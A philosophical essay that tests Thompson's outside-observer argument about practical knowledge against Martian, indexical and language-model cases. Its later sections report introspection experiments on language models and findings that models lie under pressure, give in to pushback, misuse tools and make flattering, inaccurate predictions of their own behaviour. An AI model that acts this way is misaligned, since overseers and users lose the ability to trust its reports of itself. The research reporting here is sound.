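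Perhaps the observer has his own method for judging which practical thoughts are sound in a human being. But then human beings could use his instruments or read his notes, and they would have a way of judging that didn't rely on their own practical judgments. If Thompson is right that there is no such way, observation alone can't show anybody which practical thoughts are sound. Thompson could avoid the conflict by limiting the self-same facts to pain, hunger and thought. That would be a large concession, because he introduces ethical knowledge as another case in which people know from within what an observer might know from outside.

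Suppose the Martian is writing the chapter on promises in his own monograph and has to choose between "human beings keep their promises" and "human beings keep their promises unless they can gain by breaking them". Thompson says an alien could accept the formal part of naturalism without alteration, including the claim that "unjust" marks a defect in a human being as a human being. So the Martian knows what sort of sentence he wants, but he still has to work out which one is true.

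If an outside observer watched ten thousand promises and saw people keep eight thousand of them, he still wouldn't know whether keeping promises is characteristic of human beings. The two thousand broken promises may be failures, like the jellyfish eggs that die. Or, as Callicles would say, most people may be too timid to do what a healthy human being does. A bigger sample wouldn't help him decide between these explanations.

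So the Martian asks what promising does for human beings. Primatologists made progress in explaining infanticide among chimpanzees by asking this sort of question, and it works even for behaviour that looks pointless, such as the hours children spend pretending to be dragons and shopkeepers. In a note to *How to Be an Ethical Naturalist*, Frey cites psychological research suggesting that such games prepare children to control themselves and to feel for other people. The Martian can also follow Anscombe's argument from the harvest and conclude that human beings need promises.

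But a practice can survive a lot of cheating. Among bluegill sunfish, some males build nests and guard the eggs, while smaller males dart in and fertilise eggs that the nest-builder then looks after. Biologists usually say that male bluegills reproduce in more than one way, not that the small males are defective. The Martian could similarly say that most human beings keep their promises and some live by breaking them, which is compatible with all the harvests he has seen.

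Then the Martian listens to what people say. Unlike sunfish, human beings apologise. Those who break promises often hide it or make excuses, and they complain bitterly when others break promises to them. This is much better evidence that a promise-breaker falls short of a standard. But people have been just as sincere in blaming slaves for running away, so the Martian has to decide which reproaches come from a sound human understanding and which are imposed from outside, like the wire on a bonsai. Ruth can say that the slave did nothing wrong, whereas the Martian can only record that she says so and that most people now agree. In some earlier centuries he would have recorded something else.

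A Martian observer could consult his own conscience, if Martians have one. But if, as Thompson says, we have no idea what reasons Martians have, the Martian presumably has no idea what ours are. So he would be judging human beings by the standards of the Martian life form. If justice matters in Martian life, he will find Ruth's view obvious, and if it doesn't, he may well prefer that of Callicles.

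He can pick some human beings and write down what they tell him, as a colour-blind man asks his wife which tie is green. If he picks well, his chapter will be true, but his observations give him no way to decide whom to pick. Ruth also has to decide whom to listen to, and she may get it wrong, but she can use some judgment of her own.

### The shopper, the two gods and Mary

Ruth might have a fact about herself that the Martian lacks, or an experience, or an ability. Philosophers have well-known examples of each.

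In "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" (1979), the American philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each lap, until Perry realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he could express his new belief only by saying "I".

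David Lewis extended the idea in the same year. He imagined two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world. They know that one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and that the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis concluded that some knowledge consists in ascribing a property to oneself, and that nobody can get it just by learning propositions.

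These examples fit the girl the Martians adopted, who could read a whole monograph on human beings without realising that it was about her. But the Martian investigator already knows what kind of creature he is. Unlike Perry, he doesn't miss a truth about himself by not believing "I am human", because it is false when he thinks it.

A first-person fact also isn't enough to make Ruth's knowledge practical. Perry stopped his trolley when he realised that he was the shopper spilling sugar, but he did so because he already wanted that shopper to stop. Someone who enjoyed spilling sugar could have made the same discovery and carried on. Likewise, Müller's sceptic knows that he is human and still asks why he should do what human beings do. Perry's example helps to explain Thompson's comparison between "human" and "I" by showing how Ruth can think of the human form as hers, but it doesn't explain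 how she knows what belongs to that form.

In Frank Jackson's example about experience, as BonJour restates it, Mary is a brilliant neurophysiologist who has lived only in black-and-white surroundings and has learned everything from black-and-white books and television. She knows all the physical facts about how people see colours. In Jackson's story, she then sees something red for the first time and seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded in 1982 that physical science leaves some facts out, though he later changed his mind. Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains only abilities, such as recognising and imagining red. Others say that she finds a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew.

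A Martian without nerves would know about toothache roughly as Jackson's Mary knows about red before she sees it. If Jackson's original argument was right, the Martian lacks a fact even in Thompson's easiest case. Thompson can reply that he was writing about a different fact, that human beings have a capacity for pain. The Martian knows this even if he lacks a fact about how a toothache feels.

The comparison with Mary works much less well for promises. Ruth, scraping ice at ten past eight, may feel nothing except cold fingers. A man whose parents taught him to despise foreigners may feel real shame after helping one. This may be the same kind of feeling Ruth would have after letting Tom down, so the feeling can't show which of them is right to be ashamed. Mary could learn what she lacked from one look at a tomato, but a pill that gave the Martian five minutes of human guilt wouldn't help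 him finish his chapter.

The Martian's case also differs from Mary's in what we can stipulate. Jackson stipulates that Mary knows every physical fact and asks whether there are other kinds of fact. We cannot stipulate that the Martian knows every fact about what is good in a human being, because it is disputed whether his methods can discover those facts.

### The linguist and the native speaker

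Ruth might instead have an ability, like that of the native speakers whom Thompson's linguist studies. When the linguist asks them whether one can say a certain sentence, they try it out and hear whether it is right, rather than reporting on a survey of what other speakers do. The linguist can't yet do this, but she may eventually be able to state rules that none of her informants could.

This model fits practical self-knowledge best of the three. A competent speaker can handle sentences that nobody has uttered before, and Ruth needs a similar ability. When her daughter wakes with a fever on Thursday, she can't work out from a list of promises people have kept whether to leave the child with a neighbour and drive Tom, or to phone him and apologise. The model also explains why Ruth may be bad at describing what she knows, and why the Martian needs informants.

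It is not clear, though, that he could write the equivalent of a complete grammar. Jacobs (2023) quotes McDowell's remark that we grasp a conception of right conduct "as it were, from the inside out". Jacobs takes this to mean that practical wisdom contains no separate criterion of right action like the utilitarian's principle of utility. If so, the Martian could record every verdict Ruth has given and still have no rule from which to derive the next one. He would lack an ability, and therefore also some facts, such as what Ruth should do on Thursday.

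Thompson writes that his linguist can also tell whether an informant's statement is true, provided that she knows about the matter under discussion. If an informant says that snow is falling, she can look out of the window, because both of them can observe the weather even before they share a language. The Martian has no comparable way to check Ruth's claim that promises are to be kept. If her reasons needn't be reasons for him, it is hard to say how he could find out whether she is right.

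The comparison has two other limits. First, a fluent speaker may have no loyalty to the language, and a clever man may be able to tell which acts are unjust without caring about any of them, so what Ruth has must include a readiness to act. Second, a linguist can become fluent by living with her informants. If the Martian could learn justice by living in Ruth's village, not being human would be less of an obstacle than it seemed.

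### Facts, evidence and concepts

The Martian might depend on human beings in three ways. There might be no facts for him to know unless human beings had knowledge of their own. He might be able to get evidence of the facts only from human beings. Or the concepts needed to think of the facts might be available only to human beings. Thompson, Rödl and Ometto accept different combinations of these kinds of dependence.

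| | The facts exist only because insiders have knowledge | The evidence comes only from insiders | Only insiders have the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Yes. Knowing how to live helps to make human life what it is. | Yes for ethics, if we have "no way of judging" except by our own practical judgments. No for pain or thought. | No. The Martian can know the same facts. |
| Rödl | Yes. An action and the agent's knowledge of it are one reality. | His argument doesn't turn on this. | Yes, in his later work, though the insiders are all who think practically and not a species. |
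| Ometto | Yes for a person's reasons for acting. He doubts that this explains norms. | His argument doesn't turn on this. | Perhaps. Knowing the human form may require sharing in human life. |

If the facts exist only because insiders know them, an outsider's knowledge of them depends on the insiders' knowledge. Ometto says this about one side of his dilemma, where the Martian anthropologist can know what is good in human beings only because human beings already know it practically. But the Martian needn't be missing anything. A banknote is worth five pounds only because people accept it at that value, and a Martian economist could still know every price in London.

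Relying on insiders for evidence doesn't always leave a gap either. Juries rely on witnesses and often find out what happened. A gap appears when the witnesses disagree and the jury has no other way to tell who is right. This is common in ethics. The Martian's notes could be accurate about what almost everyone agrees on, such as that parents should feed their children, and unreliable about Callicles and the runaway slave.

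This should trouble naturalists, because for Frey the possibility of knowing human life from outside separates them from constructivists. Constructivists can accept that the Martian could interview people and record their considered judgments. If he can learn about justice only in this way, the naturalist has given him no access that a constructivist would deny him. The Martian needs some independent check on those judgments. Anscombe's argument about what promises are for provides one, but it is too coarse to distinguish Ruth's way of life from the sunfish's.

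A naturalist could reply that a fact can be independent of human judgment even if only human judgment can detect it. A bottle of wine is corked or not whatever anybody thinks, but for a long time only people with good noses could tell. A chemist can now test the wine for the compound that causes the smell, but nobody has found a comparable way to check Ruth's judgment about promises. Without one, the naturalist can still coherently say that there is an independent fact, but the Martian's example no longer gives us any reason to believe it.

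Dependence for concepts would limit the outside observer most, though it can be stronger or weaker. Hueck reports that Kant and Hans Jonas placed the conditions for knowing organic life in our own mental faculties and inner experience. If the knower only has to be alive and have an inner life, the Martian meets the condition. McDowell's view is more demanding. A Martian could learn to use the word "kosher" correctly from a book of rules, without sharing the faith. The word "tactful" is harder to learn, because no book lists all the tactful remarks, and someone who doesn't care about people's feelings will probably misjudge new cases, such as what to say at a funeral.

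Even then, he can borrow the word. Hilary Putnam admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still know there was an elm in the garden if a gardener told him. The Martian can likewise know from Ruth that a remark was tactless. As long as the Martian can borrow words this way, depending on insiders for concepts is just a way of depending on them for evidence, and he misses only what no reliable insider has told him.

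On Rödl's later view, an outsider cannot have even derivative knowledge of the good, borrowed from human beings. A Martian who himself thinks that promises are to be kept is not an outsider, because thinking it is enough to belong, and a Martian who only notes that human beings think it hasn't begun to think about the good. Even on Rödl's 2007 account of people who address each other as "you", the Martian would stop being an outside observer if he made Ruth a promise. Thompson would say that he was still a Martian, though one who now makes promises to human beings.

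Ometto tentatively suggests that we may know one another's actions only by sharing in human living. If so, the Martian's grasp would also be incomplete, not just derivative. For Thompson, the Martian's notes about pain and thought can be complete in every respect that matters to the argument, but his notes about justice will have gaps wherever he can't tell which human beings to trust.

### Someone brought up to cheat

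Leo comes from a family of swindlers who taught him to use promises to lure people in. Unlike the adopted girl, he knows the first-person fact that he is human. He also has feelings, and would be ashamed to let his brothers down. But he lacks Ruth's ability to tell what he owes to people outside the family, and her readiness to act on it. He therefore lacks much the same thing as the Martian, although he bears the human form.

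Thompson allows for this when he says that this knowledge is missing in some individuals, as teeth can be. The comparison marks a difference between Leo and the Martian, since nobody would call a Martian defective for not having thirty-two teeth. But the difference concerns what each ought to have. Leo may even be worse off than the Martian at finding things out, because he gets the wrong answers when he applies his human practical judgments, whereas the Martian at least knows that he has to ask somebody.

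The Martian's monograph could remedy part of Leo's ignorance. Suppose the Martian happened to choose Ruth and her friends as informants, and Leo reads the chapter on promises. He learns that human beings keep their promises and that those who don't are defective. But he knows this from outside, as the Martian does, and he may use the chapter as a guide to which people are easiest to cheat. If the Martian had interviewed Leo's family instead, the chapter would have matched what Leo already believed, and he would have learned nothing from it.

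Suppose that one of Thompson's twin humans moves into the village. He is exactly like Ruth's neighbours but bears a different life form, so he has to observe them before he can tell that they live as he does. He can then judge as well as Ruth whether she should drive Tom to the clinic when her daughter has a fever. Thompson can insist that the twin human is an outsider who resembles us and that Leo is one of us in whom something has gone wrong. But if Ruth needed someone else to drive Tom on Thursday, she would do better to ask the twin human than Leo.

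## Whether an AI system is an outside observer

Ruth could also put her Thursday problem to a language model, a program that developers train on a very large amount of writing until it can continue almost any text sensibly. She types that she has promised to drive Tom to the eye clinic and that her daughter has woken with a fever. Within seconds the model gives her advice, perhaps to ring Tom at once, apologise and help him find another lift. This is probably better advice than Leo would have given, and the Martian could not have advised her without asking somebody.

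Thompson's lecture doesn't discuss machines, so anything it implies about an AI system has to be inferred. His premises allow at least three answers. The system may have no grasp of human life at all, it may be another outside observer, or it may partly share in human thought because it has learned human language.

### Lifeless, alien or one of us

If Thompson's premise that only living things think is true, the model lacks even the derivative grasp that the brother behind the door had of his sisters' card game. Ruth would be consulting something like a well-indexed advice manual, which can contain good advice without understanding any of it. Hueck's *Conditions of Knowability of Organic Life* collects similar remarks, including Hans Jonas's claim that "life can only be known by life". *Talking about Large Language Models*, a paper by a computer scientist, also warns that talking to such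 a program can create the illusion of a thinking creature, although these systems are by nature "fundamentally not like us".

Neither remark is as strong as Thompson's premise that every thinker has to be an organism. Jonas is talking about knowledge of *life*, so a lifeless thing might still know other things, such as a railway timetable. The other remark, about being fundamentally not like us, applies to Martians too. Thompson's premise would rule the model out, but a functionalist can still deny it.

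Suppose, then, that the model does think. A Martian who uses Thompson's "first life form" concept refers to Martians, so the model would refer to its own form, and whatever it knew from within would concern that form. It would know about human beings only as the Martian does. But it's hard to say what the model's form would be. Its bearer might be the stored numbers that training produced, a single conversation, or the polite assistant that the developers trained the program to act as. The expert on the reef could settle such questions about her jelly by finding more jellies and seeing how they lived. People already know what the assistant is supposed to do, because its makers decided. A model that insults its users is defective, like a toaster that burns the bread, by a standard that comes from people's purposes.

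The case for counting the model as a participant starts from language. If it has a concept of promising, it got that concept from people who make promises. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) accepts that language models carry out language games, Wittgenstein's term for the activities in which people use words, but adds that the human operator typically supplies the intent. Developers now also give models longer tasks that involve using software tools and taking many steps on their own, though a person usually still sets the task.

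Thompson's account of how far practical thoughts reach doesn't exclude this reading. When someone thinks that one has reason to keep promises, he says, the thought can apply at most "wherever we may find instanced that by which this thought is thought". If "that by which" means the human life form as biology describes it, the thought doesn't apply to the model. But Thompson adds that his explanation uses no biological concept and appeals only to what makes practical thought thought and what makes it practical. Someone could reply that when the model reasons from "I promised" to "I'd better ring him", it makes an inference that people made first, in a language they made, and that whatever makes this inference practical thinking in Ruth also makes it practical thinking in the model.

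Thompson excludes the twin humans because their form of life arose separately, so descent matters, but this doesn't settle whether an AI system is an outside observer. The model's English descends from Ruth's, which puts it closer to her in that one respect than a twin human is, though much further away in nearly all others. A defender of Thompson can say that speaking our language doesn't give anyone our life form, since a Martian who learns English remains a Martian. That is true of the Martian, but he had reasons of his own before he learned English, and the model had none. If the model has practical thoughts at all, it is more natural to describe them as an odd offshoot of ours than as an alien's, but according to the premise about life, it has none.

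### Learning from what people say

The Martian sees Ruth scraping ice at eight in the morning and has to work out from her movements what she is doing. A language model starts with what people write, including many sentences like "I'm up early because I promised my neighbour a lift", in which the writer expresses her own practical knowledge. The model is more like a brother who hears everyone in the house explain what they are doing, but never sees them do it, than like a distant observer.

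This only resembles testimony. When the brother believes his sister, he relies on her as someone who knows what she is doing. Training raises the probability the model gives to whichever word came next in the text, and it does so in the same way for a sincere letter, a novel and one of Leo's messages to a victim. So a model primarily learns what people say. It can learn what they do only as far as true statements form different patterns in the text from false ones, which they often do, since true accounts of the same event tend to agree.

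The brother can learn from testimony what is happening ("I'm taking the camera up") and why ("the storks are back"), as well as general judgments, such as that promises are to be kept. But he doesn't come to know the action as his sister knows it, because he can correct only his opinion. Testimony also doesn't reliably pass on the ability to judge new cases, since someone can hear many verdicts on bad joints without learning to see what is wrong with the next one.

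What people learn by testimony can still become practical. Thompson says that parents bring children to practical truth "by example and precept", and precept is a kind of testimony. Anscombe allows that a person may know by hearsay the facts on which she acts. If a man takes a tablet because his doctor has told him that it lowers blood pressure, and the doctor is right, he knows without observation that he is lowering his blood pressure. So the model's dependence on what other people have written doesn't show that it couldn't know what it was doing. But the model differs from a child in that it receives precepts without being made to act on them. A mother who tells her son to return a borrowed bicycle also makes him wheel it round to its owner.

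### Can a model know its own states?

If a model had a form of its own and knew something of it from within, we would expect it to know some of its own states without inferring them from its output. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which is also one of Thompson's examples.

Much of the recent work starts from a finding by Jan Betley and colleagues. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), they showed in 2025 that models can describe habits acquired through fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) without being trained to report them. For example, a model that has learned to choose risky options can describe itself as a risk-taker. The same paper finds that a very small addition to the network is enough to produce this ability, and that the ability covers only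 one domain at a time, which suggests something narrower than a general view of oneself.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied how such reports come about. They invented 100 characters, each with hidden preferences about some kind of object. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about the noise of a washing machine and little about its price. They trained a model to choose on each character's behalf without ever stating the preferences, then asked it in a separate conversation to put numbers on them. Partway through training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences (where 1 is a perfect match), but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its own choices. After more training of the same kind, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had become able to report its preferences although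 the training contained no reports.

They then compared 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well, where one model in each pair reported accurately and the other did not. For each model they estimated how much each part of the added network contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34 against 0.08. This is fairly good evidence that the accurate models' reports and choices partly share a source and don't match merely by chance. But the setting is artificial, and the preferences were those of a fictional character, Gregor Samsa. Of the Qwen3 models they tried, only the largest recovered accurate reports under ordinary training.

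Outside such settings the results are much worse. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested twelve models on nine evaluations of behaviour, including how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, lies under pressure, misuses tools or breaks rules on longer tasks. Each model was asked to predict its own rates in different situations. When a model was given only a description of the situation, its predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with its behaviour. Showing it the exact questions raised this to 0.24. But its answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the model's behaviour as well as its answers about itself, at 0.28, and other models' answers about *themselves* predicted it better, at 0.35.

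The frontier models that Blandfort and Pawar tested did no better at self-report, though the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a small improvement. They suggest that the models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them. If so, even a model's knowledge of its own kind is largely secondhand.

There is some evidence, however, that language models have privileged access to themselves. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that a model's judgments about grammar matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. The survey calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, which seems right.

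### Injected thoughts

Other experiments interfere with the model directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked a model about a word such as "bread" and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. He subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that stands for bread. Later he added this pattern to the network's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the word in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Since it reported the injection before mentioning the word, it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output.

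Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with 821 words on two large open models. One of the models, Qwen, reported an injection on up to 53.9 per cent of trials, depending on where they added the pattern, but named the right word on at most 13.9 per cent. Of its wrong answers, 74.8 per cent were "apple". They conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and that they then make up the content.

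Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt even the first half. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Models that had passed the original test often classified these trials as injections too, and they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart even when offered "the text manipulated me" as a separate option. A general sensitivity to oddity would explain this. Singh and colleagues conclude only that passing the original test doesn't show that models can introspect, not that they can't.

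*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model that has only learned to continue text claims to detect an injection about as often when there isn't one (42.3 per cent) as when there is. It begins to tell the difference only after preference training, in which developers show it pairs of answers and reinforce the better one. This bears on the comparison with testimony because human writing alone did not produce the ability, whatever it is.

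In the test most interesting for a reader of Anscombe, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked the model about it. The model typically said the word was an accident, much as someone rejects Anscombe's question "Why?" by answering "I didn't mean to". But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depends partly on its earlier states and not only on whether the word fits.

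This experiment is closer to Anscombe than the others, but it tests something like memory of an intention. The model gives its answer after the word has appeared, so the answer can't be what made producing the word intentional. Lindsey also warns that the abilities he finds are unreliable and may not have the philosophical significance they have in humans.

### Why success would not be enough

If later experiments removed these doubts, and a model could report its own states as reliably as Ruth can report a toothache, it could follow Thompson's argument from its own case to its kind, but it would learn a fact about models rather than human beings.

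Even if the model is partly a participant in human thought, introspection is the wrong place to look. Ruth doesn't learn that promises are to be kept by inspecting her own states. Singh and colleagues mention the "transparent" way of knowing one's beliefs, by thinking about their subject matter, but criticize only the claim that models inspect their hidden states. A model that failed every injection test could still know what a promise requires, if it knows anything at all. Passing them all might make it no wiser about promises, just as Leo is no wiser about them for knowing that he is lying.

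Practical knowledge would show in how a model's statements fit with what it does, and Anscombe's example of the shopper and the detective is useful here. AI researchers have used her work on intention for other purposes. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), for example, cites her distinction between three forms of intention and measures intention by modelling what an agent knows and examining its behaviour, which is roughly the position of the brother in the hall. Blandfort and Pawar likewise treat a model's "I wouldn't give in" like the detective's record, scoring it as wrong if the model does give in. A person who says this is usually making up her mind, so if she gives in, the mistake is in what she does.

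One could therefore object that the test finds the error in the model's statement when it lies in the model's conduct. But a resolution has to make some difference to conduct, and the models' statements about themselves understated harmful behaviour by 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with their statements about AI agents in general. To find out whether such a statement is more than a flattering forecast, researchers would have to test whether making it changes what the model does next.

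An AI system can also follow constraints better than it can state them. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4 to 90 per cent, while its ability to list the constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. This resembles the joiner who handles oak well and can't explain how. It also resembles an animal with a habit, and these results don't show which comparison is right.

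### What Nora owes her father

People disagree about whether a grown child should take in an ageing parent, as in this invented case. Nora's father is eighty-three, lives alone two hours away and has fallen twice since Easter. He would like to move in with her, but she has a small flat, a job and two teenagers. He was often harsh when she was a child, but he also worked nights for years to pay for her training. She might ask a language model three different things.

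| | Predicting | Explaining | Settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's question | What would most people tell me to do? | Why would they tell me that? | What do I owe him? |
| What makes an answer right | What people would in fact tell her | What their verdicts depend on | What she does owe him |
| How to check it | Ask them | Change details of the case and see which verdicts change | Only by making further judgments about what counts as a reason |

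A model should be good at predicting what people will say, because its training text contains more accounts of ageing parents than anyone could read in a lifetime. This can help Nora if she is worried about what her aunts will say. But the predictions would be just as accurate if everybody were wrong. A model trained only on slaveholders' letters could predict very well what slaveholders would say about a runaway.

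Explanation goes further. Someone could remove the night shifts from the story and see whether fewer people tell Nora to take her father in, which would suggest that gratitude partly explains their advice. Or the verdicts might become milder when Nora is replaced by a son, Neil. Nora would then have grounds to discount some of the advice, but only because she already thinks that a daughter doesn't owe more than a son. Someone who thinks that daughters do owe more would take the same finding as a sign that people see the matter clearly. The Martian could make all these discoveries too.

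When the model tells Nora to find her father a flat near hers, the same words might be a prediction of what sensible people would say or an attempt to settle the question. Anscombe's shopping list suggests a way to tell which. Suppose Nora replies that nine people in ten think she should take him in. If the model was predicting, it made a mistake and should change its answer. If it was trying to settle the question, their opinion is at most some evidence that it missed something. In practice the test is unreliable, because models sometimes abandon correct answers merely because a user pushes back, and developers could presumably also train a model to keep its answer whatever users say.

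Nora's question arises because human beings spend years in their parents' care, and many need care again at the end of their lives. A model has had no childhood and won't grow old, but this may matter less than it seems. Nora has never been old either, and a friend who grew up without parents could still give her good advice, partly from what other people have told him.

A more serious difference is that nothing the model does could bear out its advice about caring for a parent. If a friend told Nora to look for a care home and then took in her own mother, Nora would learn something about how seriously the friend meant it. The model has no parent to care for, so Nora cannot check its advice this way. Honesty is different, because researchers can compare what a model outputs about honesty with whether it lies.

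### Relying on the answer

If Nora simply accepts the model's verdict, she has to trust whatever produced it, including the people who wrote the training text and those who decided which answers to reinforce. In choosing answers about parents or promises, the developers do much the same as the Martian when he chooses his informants, and they use their own practical judgment to do it. Their choice makes little difference on questions that hardly anyone disputes and the most difference where people disagree. A good record on the easy questions doesn't help much with the disputed ones, since Leo also agrees that parents should feed their children.

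Nora needs to trust the model less when it gives her reasons than when it tells her which plan is right. Suppose it replies that her father has asked for company but hasn't said that he can't manage alone. Nora can ring him to check, and she can judge for herself how much it matters. She can do this even if only living things can think, because a remark in a book can also draw someone's attention to a reason. So she does better to ask for the reasons for and against each plan than to ask which one is right, though a model, like any adviser, may leave out a consideration.

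Asking several models also helps less than it seems to. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' reports about themselves tend to agree, probably because they reflect the same writing. If the same is true of their moral judgments, which the study did not test, three models that agree about Nora's father count as closer to one adviser than to three.

Whether the model is a participant affects how to describe its mistakes. If it is a lifeless record or an outside observer, a bad answer about Nora's father comes from bad sources or a bad inference about human beings. If it shares in human practical thought, it may have had a bad upbringing, and Thompson's worry about practical bonsai applies to models too. Developers who reinforce the answers that users like may produce a model that is praised for being agreeable but has a deformed sense of what people owe each other. In every case, Nora's precaution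 is to check the reasons the model gives.

She needs to take more care if she lets the model act for her, for example by dealing with the care agency and answering her father's messages. She may want to know whether it would tell him a comforting lie. Its assurance that it wouldn't is poor evidence, because such answers tend to flatter the model. Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring the behaviour directly or, where that is impossible, asking what AI agents in general would do or looking at how a similar model has behaved.
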